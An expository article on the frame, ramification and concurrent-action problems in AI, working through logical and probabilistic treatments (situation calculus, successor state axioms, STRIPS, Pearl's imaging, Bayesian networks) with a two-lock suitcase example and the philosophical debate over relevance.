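# The Frame, Ramification and Concurrent-Action Problems in Probabilistic Terms

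## The three problems and their probabilistic form

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating, in a formal model, what an action leaves unchanged without listing its non-effects one by one. It emerged in the late 1960s, when artificial intelligence researchers wanted programs to work out the results of actions by logical deduction. The related ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects, and the concurrent-action problem concerns the joint effect of actions that happen at once. In 1994 the computer scientist Judea Pearl restated all three in terms of how much probability an action moves from each state of the world to each other state. Anyone who models a robot or a hospital patient, where actions sometimes fail, has to specify this.

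### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows that two rules are enough to produce the original frame problem. After someone paints an object a colour, it has that colour, and after someone moves an object to a place, it is in that place. Suppose object A starts out red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the rules entail only that it is in the garden, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

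The missing premises can be added as *frame axioms*, formulas stating that a given action does not change a given fact. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. With these two axioms, it follows that the object is blue and in the garden. A *fact* here is a feature of the world that can change over time, also called a *fluent*. Larger models need many frame axioms because most actions leave most facts unchanged. A model with M actions and N facts needs almost M × N of them. With twenty actions and fifty facts, if each action changes two facts, the model needs 960 frame axioms.

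John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes stated the frame problem in 1969. They had encountered it while trying to prove that a person who looks up a number and dials it will end up in conversation. To complete the proof, they had to add the hypothesis that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number.

What a modeller would like instead is one general rule, that a fact stays as it is unless something changes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common sense law of inertia, and the word for a fact's keeping its value in this way is *persistence*. The law is awkward to write in ordinary logic because its exceptions have no end. Moving an object does change its colour if the destination is a pot of paint, and nobody can list all such cases beforehand. Logicians have nonetheless found workable methods, among them the successor state axiom, a single formula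 per fact that collects everything able to change it, and the encyclopedia judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". (Philosophers often use the same name for a wider puzzle, how a reasoner can tell what is relevant to a situation at all.)

### Indirect and simultaneous effects

Painting and moving are unusually simple actions because their rules state all their effects. Effects stated this way are *direct effects*. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with further effects. Flipping a switch lights a bulb, which brightens the room, so a person can sit and read there. It would be odd to mention reading in a description of the switch, since it follows from a general law about lit rooms. A change that follows from a direct effect through such laws is an *indirect effect*, or *ramification*. The ramification problem is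 to account for these changes correctly without writing them into every action.

Indirect effects complicate the frame problem, because applying inertia to every fact that an action's description leaves out would keep the room unfit for reading with the bulb on. A model therefore has to separate the unmentioned facts that persist from those that change. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) requires a solution in which the direct effects hold, untouched facts persist, and any other changes follow from the direct ones, without a list of indirect effects as input.

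Simultaneous actions raise a different difficulty. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, imagine a glass of water on a table. The water spills if only one side of the table is lifted, whether by a robot or by something else, but if both sides rise together, the glass stays level. A model that applies the two lifts one after the other, in either order, predicts a spill, so no ordering of the separate effects gives the joint effect. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, who use the same table, point out that a modeller can always treat each combination of actions as a separate action. They are right, but the model may then need many more actions, since ten actions have 1,023 non-empty combinations.

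### A suitcase with two locks

One small example can illustrate all three problems. It is adapted from the spring-loaded suitcase that Lin introduced in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (1995) as a puzzle about ramifications. The suitcase is still a textbook example, and *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, includes a version with a key for each latch.

Suppose a red suitcase has two locks. Turning a closed lock opens it with probability 0.9. The case springs open exactly when both locks are open. Nothing else changes, so turning an open lock leaves it open. The model has four facts: whether lock 1 is open, whether lock 2 is open, whether the case is open and whether it is red. A *state* assigns a value to every fact, so there are sixteen states, but the spring rules out half of them (for instance, those with both locks open and the case shut). The two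 actions are turning lock 1 and turning lock 2.

Two actions and four facts make eight pairs. Two of these pairs are direct effects, since turning a lock changes that lock. Four others need frame axioms, because turning either lock changes neither the other lock nor the colour. With so few facts, the frame problem is only a nuisance, but each new fact, such as the suitcase's stickers, name tag, contents or the room it stands in, requires another formula for every action.

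The remaining two pairs link the locks with the case, and there the ramification problem appears. Turning lock 1 opens the case if lock 2 is open, but not otherwise. A modeller could write this condition into the description of turning lock 1, and the corresponding condition into that of turning lock 2. But the modeller would have to write it again for each new action that opens a lock, such as picking it or breaking it with a hammer, even though the spring works the same way each time. Worse, if a careless frame axiom states that turning a lock does not change whether the case is open, then successfully turning the last closed lock contradicts the rule about the spring.

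When both locks are closed, turning only one cannot open the case, so each turn alone has probability 0 of opening it. If two people turn both locks at the same moment and the locks fail independently, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Studying single turns cannot establish that independence, or show that each lock still opens with probability 0.9 when both are turned. If each does, the probability that both open can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, depending on how often the failures coincide. If the locks share a bolt that jams when both are turned, even the 0.9 no longer applies.

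### Transition probabilities

Logic can say that a turn may succeed or fail, but not how likely each outcome is. To include the 0.9 chance of success, a model needs a *transition probability*, written p(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. Suppose a suitcase is shut, with lock 1 closed and lock 2 open. Turning lock 1 opens both the lock and the case with probability 0.9 and leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.1. All other next states have probability 0. A square table describes the action fully, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Each row sums to 1.

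*Decision-Theoretic Planning* uses two conventions for such tables. First, an agent may attempt any action in any state, and where the action does nothing, the table gives probability 1 to staying in the same state. Second, the table covers everything that happens during the step, including events the agent does not control. In the paper's running example, a robot fetches coffee and mail in an office, and new mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step whatever the robot does, so the table for "move" includes the arrival of mail. In the suitcase example, the phrase "everything else stays as it was" expresses the assumption that nothing happens except the turn.

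Often nobody knows the present state for certain. The modeller then has a probability b(s) for each state, and the action turns this distribution into a new one:

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · p(s′ | s, a)

The probability of ending in s′ is the sum, over all possible starting states, of the probability of having been in that state times the probability of moving from it to s′. Suppose a person in the next room assigns probability 0.2 to both locks being open, 0.3 to both being closed and 0.5 to only lock 2 being open. Someone then turns lock 1. The case is now open if it was already open (0.2), or if only lock 1 was closed and the turn worked (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), so the probability that it is open is 0.65.

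### Bayesian networks and two-step networks

The table is exact, and for most purposes useless, because it grows so fast. Four facts give 16 states and 256 entries per action. The ten light bulbs of Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues have 1,024 states, hence more than a million entries to describe the flipping of one switch that affects one bulb. A usable model has to exploit the fact that most things do not bear on most other things, and the usual tool for this is the *Bayesian network*, a graph without cycles in which each variable has a probability table depending only on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete assignment:

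P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For actions the graph has to cover two moments. A *two-step network*, which the literature also calls a dynamic Bayesian network, contains every fact twice, once before the action and once after it. Most arrows run from the earlier copies to the later ones. An arrow between two facts after the action is a *same-time arrow*. For turning lock 1, the network of the suitcase has these tables:

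| Fact after the turn | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Lock 1 open | Lock 1 before | 1 if it was open, 0.9 if it was closed |
| Lock 2 open | Lock 2 before | 1 if it was open, 0 if it was closed |
| Case red | Colour before | 1 if it was red, 0 if it was not |
| Case open | Lock 1 after, lock 2 after | 1 if both are open, 0 otherwise |

The four tables have ten rows in total, with two entries in each, so they need 20 entries where the square table needs 256. The reduction grows with the size of the model. The office robot in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* has six facts and 400 states. For one of its movements, the square table needs 160,000 entries and the two-step network needs 66.

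The last row of the suitcase's network, the spring, uses same-time arrows because without them the facts after the action are independent of one another given the state before it. Suppose again that lock 1 starts closed and lock 2 open, but the modeller lets the case depend only on the locks *before* the turn. The best available entry is a probability of 0.9 that the case opens. But the network then draws the case and lock 1 separately. With probability 0.09 lock 1 opens and the case stays shut, and with another 0.09 the case opens though lock 1 is still closed. The states that the spring rules out therefore have a total probability of 0.18, even though each fact on its own has the right probability.

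So the network can represent ramifications with its same-time arrows. It helps less with the frame problem than the drop from 256 to 20 suggests, because the modeller still had to write the rows for lock 2 and for the colour just to record that neither changes. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* calls this an instance of the frame problem. Frame axioms raised the same problem in logic, with a formula instead of a table of ones and zeros. Simultaneous actions also remain a problem, because combining a network for turning lock 1 with a network for turning lock 2 does not give a network for turning both.

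### Pearl's restatement

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013), a 1994 paper that went online in 2013, explains why transition probabilities cannot be derived from ordinary probabilities about the world. A probability for every state determines how beliefs should change after any observation, by Bayes' rule, but not how they should change after an action. In Pearl's example, a person who observes a low barometer reading has learned something about an incoming storm, while a person who forces the needle down has not. Bayes' rule applied to "the reading is low" gives the same result in both cases.

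The suitcase example works the same way. The person in the next room assigns probability zero to lock 1 being open while lock 2 is closed. If a reliable witness reports that lock 1 is open, Bayes' rule eliminates the states in which it is closed, so the person becomes certain that both locks and the case are open. If someone instead forces lock 1 open, that gives no information about lock 2, so the case should be open with probability 0.7. This is the sum of the 0.2 probability that the case was already open and the 0.5 probability that only lock 1 was keeping it shut.

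One approach is to add the agent's action to the model as a variable, such as "squeezing the barometer", and condition on it. Pearl notes that influence diagrams, the standard graphs of decision theory, work like this. He objects, partly on practical grounds, that the modeller has to foresee every action and include it in the diagram, which is awkward for a circuit in which a technician might replace any component or connect anything to a voltage source.

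The alternative Pearl takes up comes from philosophy. In 1976 David Lewis, looking for an account of the probability of "if" sentences, described an operation he named *imaging*. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) quotes his description and his example. Three possible worlds have probability 1/3 each. A sentence A is true in worlds 1 and 2 and false in world 3, and world 2 is closer to world 3 than world 1 is. Conditioning on A by Bayes' rule removes world 3 and divides its probability between worlds 1 and 2 in proportion to their own, so each has 1/2. Imaging on A moves all of world 3's probability to world 2, the closest world where A is true, so world 1 has 1/3 and world 2 has 2/3.

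Bayes' rule keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the surviving worlds, while imaging moves each excluded world's probability to the nearest surviving worlds. Imaging looks right for actions, because an action changes whatever state the world is in into another. It is also defined for sentences with probability 0, on which one cannot condition. This matters for actions because people usually act to bring about something that is not yet the case.

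Lewis assumed that every world has a single closest neighbour. Peter Gärdenfors dropped the assumption in 1982 and let a world divide its probability among several. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) builds on this general form, which is also easy to connect with transition probabilities. If T(s, s′) is the proportion of the probability of s that goes to s′, the new probability of s′ is the sum of b(s) · T(s, s′) over all s, which is the formula for b′ above with T in place of p. Imaging is the special case in which the action is certain to make the sentence in question true and changes nothing where it is already true. An unreliable action is a mixture of imaging and no change. Turning lock 1 gives weight 0.9 to imaging on "lock 1 is open" and weight 0.1 to no change, so the probability that the case is open is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65,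 as before.

These results depend on which states are closest, and the theory of imaging does not specify them. Take the state in which only lock 2 is open, which has probability 0.5, and image on "lock 1 is open". A natural measure of closeness is the number of facts that differ. By that count the nearest state has both locks open and the case still shut, but the spring rules it out. Two of the states that the spring allows are tied for next closest, with two changes each. In the first, lock 1 and the case have opened and lock 2 is still open. In the second, lock 1 has opened, lock 2 has closed and the case is still shut. The second outcome is implausible to anyone who knows suitcases. Yet if the 0.5 goes to that state, the case is open with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7, and if it is split evenly between the two, with probability 0.45. Neither the count of changes nor the rule about the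 spring can decide between the two states, since both involve two changes and obey the rule.

Imaging leaves the choice of closest states almost unconstrained, and Pearl calls the task of specifying them "the probabilistic version of the infamous frame problem and its two satellites". The frame problem is to ensure that the closest states with lock 1 open agree with the present state on every fact the action does not affect, such as the suitcase being red, without going through those facts one at a time. The ramification problem is to ensure that in those states the case is open and lock 2 is where it was. The concurrent-action problem is that the distribution that follows two actions together cannot be derived from the distributions that follow each alone. Pearl remarks that a modeller would in principle have to specify every anticipated joint action in advance, a task he calls insurmountable.

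Planning programs had mostly relied on a simple rule, which Pearl calls the "delta" rule: an action that brings about q makes q true if it was false and leaves everything else unchanged. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, uses this rule, and the planner BURIDAN uses a probabilistic form in which each action is a mixture of such elementary changes. The rule is a very compact answer to the frame problem, but it fails on ramifications. When lock 1 of the suitcase is turned while lock 2 is open, the delta rule gives a state in which both locks are open and the case is shut, which the spring makes impossible. A modeller can patch the rule for this suitcase by adding the case to the effects of each turn, but that again means writing the spring into every action.

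Counting changes does not help because it treats all facts alike, whereas the spring works in one direction, opening the case when the locks are open but not closing a lock when the case is shut. Pearl proposes taking closeness from a causal theory of the domain, a network of a few basic mechanisms in which each elementary action overrides just one. Forcing lock 1 open overrides whatever was holding it closed, but the spring still works as before and lock 2 is unaffected.

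## How logic says what an action leaves unchanged

Logicians had largely dealt with the frame problem for actions whose effects are certain by the time Pearl restated it. Their best-known method is the successor state axiom, which Raymond Reiter published in 1991. Researchers have borrowed from it for probabilistic models. In *The Frame Problem and Bayesian Network Action Representations*, Boutilier and Goldszmidt use Reiter's formulas as the standard for how compact a Bayesian network of an action should be.

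### The situation calculus

Reiter worked in the *situation calculus*, the notation McCarthy and Hayes were using when they discovered the frame problem. It is ordinary logic with names for actions and situations. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(drop, S₀) is the situation that results from dropping an object in S₀. Sequences of actions are nested, so do(repair, do(drop, S₀)) is the result of a drop followed by a repair. Every changeable fact takes a situation as its argument, so broken(S₀) means that the object is broken at the start, and broken(do(drop, S₀)) means that it is broken after the drop.

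In Reiter's version of the situation calculus, a situation is a history of actions, not a state. Brachman and Levesque point out in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2003) that picking up one object and then another leads to a different situation from picking them up in the reverse order, even if the outcomes look exactly alike. The basic notation also cannot express two actions happening at once, because it always places one before the other.

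### Dropping an object

The example in Boutilier and Goldszmidt's paper has one object and four facts: whether the robot is holding the object, whether it is fragile, whether it is broken and whether there is glue. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, and after dropping anything the robot no longer holds it. Formulas that state what an action changes are *effect axioms*, and the drop needs two:

holding(s) ∧ fragile(s) → broken(do(drop, s)) ∧ ¬holding(do(drop, s))

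holding(s) ∧ ¬fragile(s) → ¬holding(do(drop, s))

The letter s stands for any situation, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then".

Nothing follows from these axioms about the glue, which a drop does not affect. There is also a gap that is easier to miss. Dropping does affect whether things are broken, but only when the robot holds the object and the object is fragile, and the axioms leave every other case open. For all they rule out, dropping a broken rubber toy might mend it. Closing both gaps takes four frame axioms, with ∨ for "or":

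(¬holding(s) ∨ ¬fragile(s)) ∧ broken(s) → broken(do(drop, s))

(¬holding(s) ∨ ¬fragile(s)) ∧ ¬broken(s) → ¬broken(do(drop, s))

hasglue(s) → hasglue(do(drop, s))

¬hasglue(s) → ¬hasglue(do(drop, s))

For each action, each fact needs two frame axioms, one for staying true and one for staying false. A model with 50 facts and 20 actions therefore needs about 2 × 50 × 20 = 2,000 frame axioms. The earlier figure of 960 for a model of this size was lower because it included only one formula per pair of action and fact, and left out the pairs in which the action changes the fact. As the rubber toy shows, those pairs need frame axioms too. A program could generate all the frame axioms from the effect axioms, but there would still be 2,000 formulas to store and reason with.

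### One formula for "broken"

Reiter's method shortens the list itself. Suppose the robot can also repair an object, which works if it is holding the object and there is glue:

holding(s) ∧ hasglue(s) → ¬broken(do(repair, s))

The derivation starts by collecting the effect axioms about "broken" and moving the name of the action to the left of the arrow, where it becomes one more condition on an arbitrary action a:

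(a = drop ∧ holding(s) ∧ fragile(s)) → broken(do(a, s))

(a = repair ∧ holding(s) ∧ hasglue(s)) → ¬broken(do(a, s))

The bracket in the upper formula is the breaking condition, and the bracket in the lower one is the mending condition. Only the layout has changed so far.

The next step adds an assumption, that these two conditions cover *every* way in which an object can become broken or stop being broken. If an intact object is broken after some action, the breaking condition must have held, and if a broken object is intact afterwards, the mending condition must have held:

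¬broken(s) ∧ broken(do(a, s)) → (a = drop ∧ holding(s) ∧ fragile(s))

broken(s) ∧ ¬broken(do(a, s)) → (a = repair ∧ holding(s) ∧ hasglue(s))

Brachman and Levesque call such formulas frame axioms in disguise. The upper one is equivalent to saying that an intact object stays intact through any action that does not meet the breaking condition. It covers painting, telephoning and every other harmless action without naming any of them.

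Now take any action in any situation. If the breaking condition holds, the object is broken afterwards. If the mending condition holds, it is intact. If neither holds, it is as it was before. One formula, with ↔ for "if and only if", covers all three cases:

broken(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop ∧ holding(s) ∧ fragile(s)) ∨ (broken(s) ∧ ¬(a = repair ∧ holding(s) ∧ hasglue(s)))

This is the *successor state axiom* for "broken". After any action, an object is broken exactly if the robot has just dropped it while it was fragile, or if it was already broken and the robot has not just repaired it. (Boutilier and Goldszmidt's printed version has "fragile" in place of "hasglue", but in their text and diagrams a repair requires glue.) Combining the conditions into a single formula also requires that no action can meet both at once, and that different names refer to different actions. If "drop" and "repair"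 named the same action, the object might have to be both broken and intact.

With an axiom of this kind for each fact, a question about the future reduces to a question about the present. Suppose the robot drops a fragile vase and then tries to repair it, with glue available. By the axiom, the vase is still broken if it was broken after the drop and the repair did not work. The repair works only if the robot is holding the vase, and after the drop the robot holds nothing. So the vase is still broken if the drop broke it, which it did, because the vase was fragile and the robot was holding it before the drop. This follows without the modeller having written down that repairing a vase on the floor has no effect.

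### What the formula saves and what it assumes

The model with 50 facts needs 50 successor state axioms in place of 2,000 frame axioms. Most of the reduction comes from the variable a, which lets one axiom cover every action. Writing a separate formula for each fact and action would still take 50 × 20 = 1,000 formulas. The full total is more than 50, because Brachman and Levesque also count one axiom per action for the conditions under which it is possible, and the axioms that keep the names of actions distinct. Twenty actions need 190 of these name axioms, one for each pair, though a single pattern generates them all.

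The axioms also stay manageable in length, because the axiom for a fact includes only the actions that can change that fact, and few actions can. If each of the twenty actions changes two facts, there are 40 effects to record. If each effect depends on two conditions, the 50 axioms together contain about 80 conditions.

A successor state axiom is correct only if its list of changes is complete. Brachman and Levesque's example of breakage includes a bomb, which breaks whatever is next to it. Adding the bomb to the model takes one new clause in the axiom for "broken" and no other changes. But if the modeller gives the robot an action "explode" and forgets that explosions break things, the axiom implies that an intact vase survives the blast. A missing frame axiom would only have left open whether the vase broke.

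The list can also be incomplete because it omits other people's actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a $20 note in a wallet in someone's pocket with one left on a shop counter. The note in the wallet will probably still be there after the shopping. If the axiom for the note on the counter mentions only its owner's actions, it implies that this note will still be there too, which is a poor conclusion.

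### Explaining changes instead of listing non-changes

Formulas that name every possible cause of a change predate Reiter's axiom. Andrew Haas proposed them in 1987 for a world with a single agent, and Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed them under the name *explanation closure*. In Schubert's opening example, a man, a robot and a cat are alone in a room. The man walks across it, and the robot picks up the box with the cat inside and carries it elsewhere. The doormat could have changed colour only if the man or the robot had painted or dyed it, and neither did, so its colour is unchanged. This reasoning doesn't need an axiom that walking leaves colours unchanged, which would be false wherever somebody else might be painting during the walk.

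Schubert's formulas go only from a change to its possible causes, so they suit cases where an action's effects are not fully known. In his test case, a robot goes to the left of two adjacent windows. Whether it is now also next to the right one depends on exactly where it stops, so an "if and only if" formula would require a precise floor plan. But we can safely assert that the robot comes to be next to an object only by going to something not far from it. This implies that painting a chair does not bring the robot next to a window, and it correctly leaves open whether going to the left window brings the robot next to the right one.

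The main alternative was to make the law of inertia a default rule, so that facts are assumed to persist unless a change can be proved. Schubert objects that such rules give too many conclusions. Suppose the robot drops an intact cup, and nobody knows whether it is fragile. By default the cup stays intact. But fragile cups break when the robot drops them, so the rule implies, without any evidence, that this one was not fragile. Explanation closure leaves open whether the cup was fragile and whether it broke. And if an intact cup is broken after some unknown action, closure implies that the action was a drop, which the default rule cannot do. Schubert acknowledges that all this assumes a well-behaved world, one "free of booby-trapped boxes and meteor strikes".

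### Add lists and delete lists

The planning language STRIPS gets the effect of persistence by procedure. It stores a state as a list of the facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, an *add list* of facts to put on the list and a *delete list* of facts to strike off it. In the basic language an action's effects cannot depend on circumstances, so the drop has to become two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
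|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a fragile object | holding, fragile | holding | broken |
| Drop a sturdy object | holding, not fragile | holding | (nothing) |
| Repair | holding, hasglue | broken | (nothing) |

If the list is "holding, fragile, hasglue", dropping the object changes it to "fragile, hasglue, broken". The entry "hasglue" is still there because the program never touched it. Drew McDermott named this the "sleeping dog" strategy because the program leaves alone anything that is not in the action's description.

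Schubert showed that the STRIPS strategy, which had a reputation for being efficient but outside proper logic, is sound given explanation closure axioms. For a stationary robot that can pick up, put down, drop, paint and dye things, looking up the most recent entry about what the robot holds gives exactly the answers that follow from the axioms, provided each step's preconditions provably hold.

STRIPS cannot leave a fact undecided. According to lecture notes from York University, it succeeds only when information is complete, and the table shows why. A robot that does not know whether the vase is fragile cannot tell which of the two drops it is about to perform. The successor state axiom still implies that an intact vase in the robot's grip will be broken after the drop if and only if it is fragile.

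### How far the problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the frame problem considers the technical version more or less solved, based on work by Murray Shanahan, Reiter and Vladimir Lifschitz, who do not all favour the same solution. In 1980 Reiter proposed a default rule, under which a fact that was true before an action is true after it whenever this is consistent with everything else that follows from the model. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* relates that the rule fell out of favour in 1987, after the Yale shooting problem, in which a closely related method allowed a gun to become unloaded without anyone touching it. The rule regained favour once researchers had written fast programs for reasoning with defaults. By 2001 it was part of the RCS Advisor, which checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre with several parts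 of its control system out of order. The Advisor's designers chose defaults over closure axioms because flipping a switch on the Shuttle had many indirect effects, and explanation closure does not extend to those straightforwardly.

Writing non-changes down briefly (the *representational* frame problem) and computing with them quickly (the *inferential* one) are separate tasks. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving only the first problem and treats the second separately. To prove that there is still glue after ten unrelated actions, a program that works back through the successor state axioms must apply the glue axiom ten times, and must do the same with the axiom for every other fact it is asked about. According to the York notes, the inferential problem has been solved in some restricted cases but is most likely unsolvable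 in general.

Even the representational solution depends on every action having a definite outcome. Brachman and Levesque give the example of flipping a coin, which can land heads or tails. Nothing in the situation before the flip determines which, so no condition can complete the statement "heads if and only if …". When Boutilier and Friedman extended the approach to such actions, they found that they had to give up some of the main intuitions behind Reiter's solution.

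The suitcase lock that opens nine times in ten is in the same position. Half of the method still applies, because a closed lock is open afterwards only if someone turned it. The other half, that turning the lock opens it, is false one time in ten.

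## Choosing the facts to represent

The first step in writing a probabilistic model of an action is to choose which facts to represent. This choice matters because the assumption that an action leaves most facts unchanged holds for some lists of facts and fails for others, even when the lists describe the same object equally well.

### Matching locks

The suitcase model has one fact for each lock. Suppose the modeller keeps "lock 1 is open" but replaces "lock 2 is open" with "the locks match", which is true when both are open or both are closed. The new facts still determine the state of both locks. For example, if lock 1 is open and the locks match, lock 2 must be open. But opening lock 1 now changes both facts, even though lock 2 stays as it was. The old model had a frame axiom that turning lock 1 leaves lock 2 unchanged, but no similar axiom holds for whether the locks match.

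The two-step network also grows. Lock 2 needed a table of only two rows, but whether the locks match after the turn depends on three parents, so its table has eight. The parents are whether the locks matched before, whether lock 1 was open before, and whether lock 1 is open after. The whole network then has sixteen rows instead of ten. The effect is larger with more locks. If a model of ten locks has one fact for lock 1 and nine for whether each other lock matches it, opening lock 1 changes all ten facts.

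### Fridgeons and grue

Jerry Fodor made a similar point in 1987 with a deliberately absurd predicate. A particle is a *fridgeon* at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. He was arguing against the sleeping dog strategy, which updates only the facts that an action changes. Eric Lormand sets out the argument in a chapter of Fetzer (1991), *Epistemology and Cognition*. The strategy saves work only if few facts change. Once a database includes facts about fridgeons, switching on the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so a program that updates only what changes still has indefinitely many facts to update. "Fridgeon" can't be dismissed as badly formed, because it uses the same basic concepts and logical operations as respectable predicates, and there are arbitrarily many others like it. The strategy therefore needs a rule that keeps out only the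 "kooky" concepts. Fodor concluded that the frame problem is "too important to leave to the hackers", because he thought that finding such a rule would mean formalising our intuitions about inductive relevance.

Fodor's argument resembles a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Something is *grue* if it is green before a certain future time t, or blue after it. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green seems to support the claim that they are all grue equally well. Goodman concluded that induction works only with the right predicates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Fodor's argument as showing much the same about the law of inertia. Grue causes a modeller more trouble than fridgeons do. Fridgeons only add to the number of changes, but an emerald that is both green and grue today cannot stay both after t, so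 a model that applies inertia to "grue" predicts that emeralds will turn blue with nobody doing anything to them.

Murray Shanahan, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, replies that fridgeons are no trouble for logic. A single formula covers every particle:

fridgeon(x, do(a, s)) ↔ particle(x) ∧ fridge-on(do(a, s))

Fodor considers the open issue metaphysical. Inertia is a reasonable assumption only given the right choice of objects and predicates, and he asks what principle determines that choice.

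Lormand thinks a program can manage without the principle. It stores only basic facts and defines all other concepts in a separate dictionary. To find out whether Nancy the neutron is a fridgeon, it looks up the definition, checks that Nancy is a particle and that the fridge is on, uses the answer and erases it. Switching the fridge on or off then changes only one stored fact. The program doesn't have to recognise kooky concepts, but it does need a way to tell which concepts are basic, and the suitcase example shows that logic alone doesn't settle this. A modeller can start with "lock 1 is open" and "the locks match" and define "lock 2 is open" from them just as easily as the other way round.

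Patrick Hayes, who had stated the frame problem with McCarthy, answered that there are plenty of pragmatic reasons to prefer green to grue. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, objects that whoever has those reasons has already chosen the right categories and only needs to pass them on to the machine. This objection is fair against a theory of intelligence but weaker against a modeller, whose job is to pass categories on. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, give one pragmatic reason for preferring some categories to others. If some food is refrigerated, it follows that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have further consequences, whereas nothing further follows from the fact that a particle is a fridgeon.

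The problem also arises with natural predicates. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, points out that the location of an elementary particle, a natural property, changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon. People ignore particles' locations because they are irrelevant to almost everything people do. If Gryz is right, Fodor's question about predicates is really a question about relevance.

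### Which facts could an action affect?

The wider frame problem that philosophers took from artificial intelligence is how a reasoner knows which facts an action could bear on without going through all the others. Gryz describes Daniel Dennett's illustration, which uses a series of robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and pulls out the wagon on which the battery stands. R1 knew that the bomb was on the same wagon, but had not worked out that the bomb would come too. The designers so build R1D1 to work out all the implications of its actions. It has just deduced that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has moved on to the revolutions of the wheels, when the bomb explodes.

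The designers' next idea is to teach the robot which implications are relevant, but relevance depends on the situation. If the battery were on the floor, it would not matter that the bomb was on the wagon. If it were −100°C outside, cold enough to freeze the bomb, the temperature would matter. Fodor argued that we cannot limit in advance what might bear on the consequences of an action, just as we cannot for a scientific theory. Hubert Dreyfus added that a list of relevant facts for each context would not help, because a program must pick out a context's relevant features before it can recognise the context, and to do that it needs a broader context, and so on without end. In Gryz's example, a viewer can see two dots in a drawing as eyes only by already seeing a face. Programs with a fixed list had succeeded only in narrow domains such as chess, where the designers knew beforehand everything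 that could matter.

Defenders of bounded rationality reply that people do not consider everything relevant either. In Sperber and Wilson's example, someone cooking for their grandmother remembers that she likes Italian food and decides on osso bucco, without recalling that she once complained about the veal. Considering all the evidence would take more effort than it was worth. Sperber and Wilson suggest that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember, and continues for as long as the effort is worthwhile. According to the encyclopedia, Fodor answers that this shows that people draw a boundary but not how they draw it. Sperber and Wilson partly answer him by saying that evolution and learning have made the things that come easily to mind more likely to be relevant, but a newly built robot has no such history.

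Lormand suggested ranking a robot's rules of inference by how reliable, how often applicable and how useful they are. He wrote that a robot could learn these rankings from experience, but that nobody could yet build one that did. Training now provides something similar. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), language models have sidestepped the frame problem because they go straight to the continuations that their training data make plausible, without searching through all the possible ones. This works in practice but does not explain relevance, and *What active inference still can't do* describes it as generally accepted that cognitive science has no comprehensive account of relevance. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, explains that Dreyfus thought the problem comes partly from assuming that representations guide intelligent behaviour. A probabilistic model is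 itself a representation, so anyone writing one cannot avoid the problem by dropping that assumption.

### What the missing arrows assume

A Bayesian network seems to offer its own way of choosing the relevant facts. To find which facts bear on whether the case will be open after lock 1 is turned, one follows the arrows backwards from "case open". They lead to the two locks but not to the colour. The procedure is mechanical and works as well for a thousand facts as for four.

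But the modeller had to leave out the arrow from the colour to the locks, and so assumed that the colour makes no difference to them. The network determines relevance only among the variables on the list, using judgements the modeller has already made. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), a review whose prose a language model wrote under the author's direction, makes this objection to causal graphs in general. The conclusions follow rigorously from the chosen variables and arrows, but the mathematics does not show that the choice was right. Anything the analyst has left out does not widen the error bars, because "it does not appear at all".

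A probability can allow for causes that the model leaves out. The 0.9 for opening a lock already covers dirt, bent keys and other causes of failure that have no variable in the model. If these causes are as common as they were when the modeller estimated the 0.9, the prediction is right on average. It goes wrong when their frequency changes. If the grease stiffens in a cold store and only half of the turns succeed, the network still gives 0.9, with no sign that anything is wrong. Fauriat describes the same failure when doctors apply a clinical prediction model to patients whose illness differs in severity from that of the original group.

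### Leaving variables out on purpose

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, take up a narrower question that has a mathematical answer. They imagine a reasoner whose causal network is too large to compute with, and ask which variables should go into the smaller network that the reasoner uses for a particular question. Their rule is to choose the small network that minimises

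KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*)

Here P is the full network's distribution over the possible answers, P\* is the small network's, and c(P\*) measures the computation the small network requires, for instance as a fixed amount per variable. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much accuracy the small network loses.

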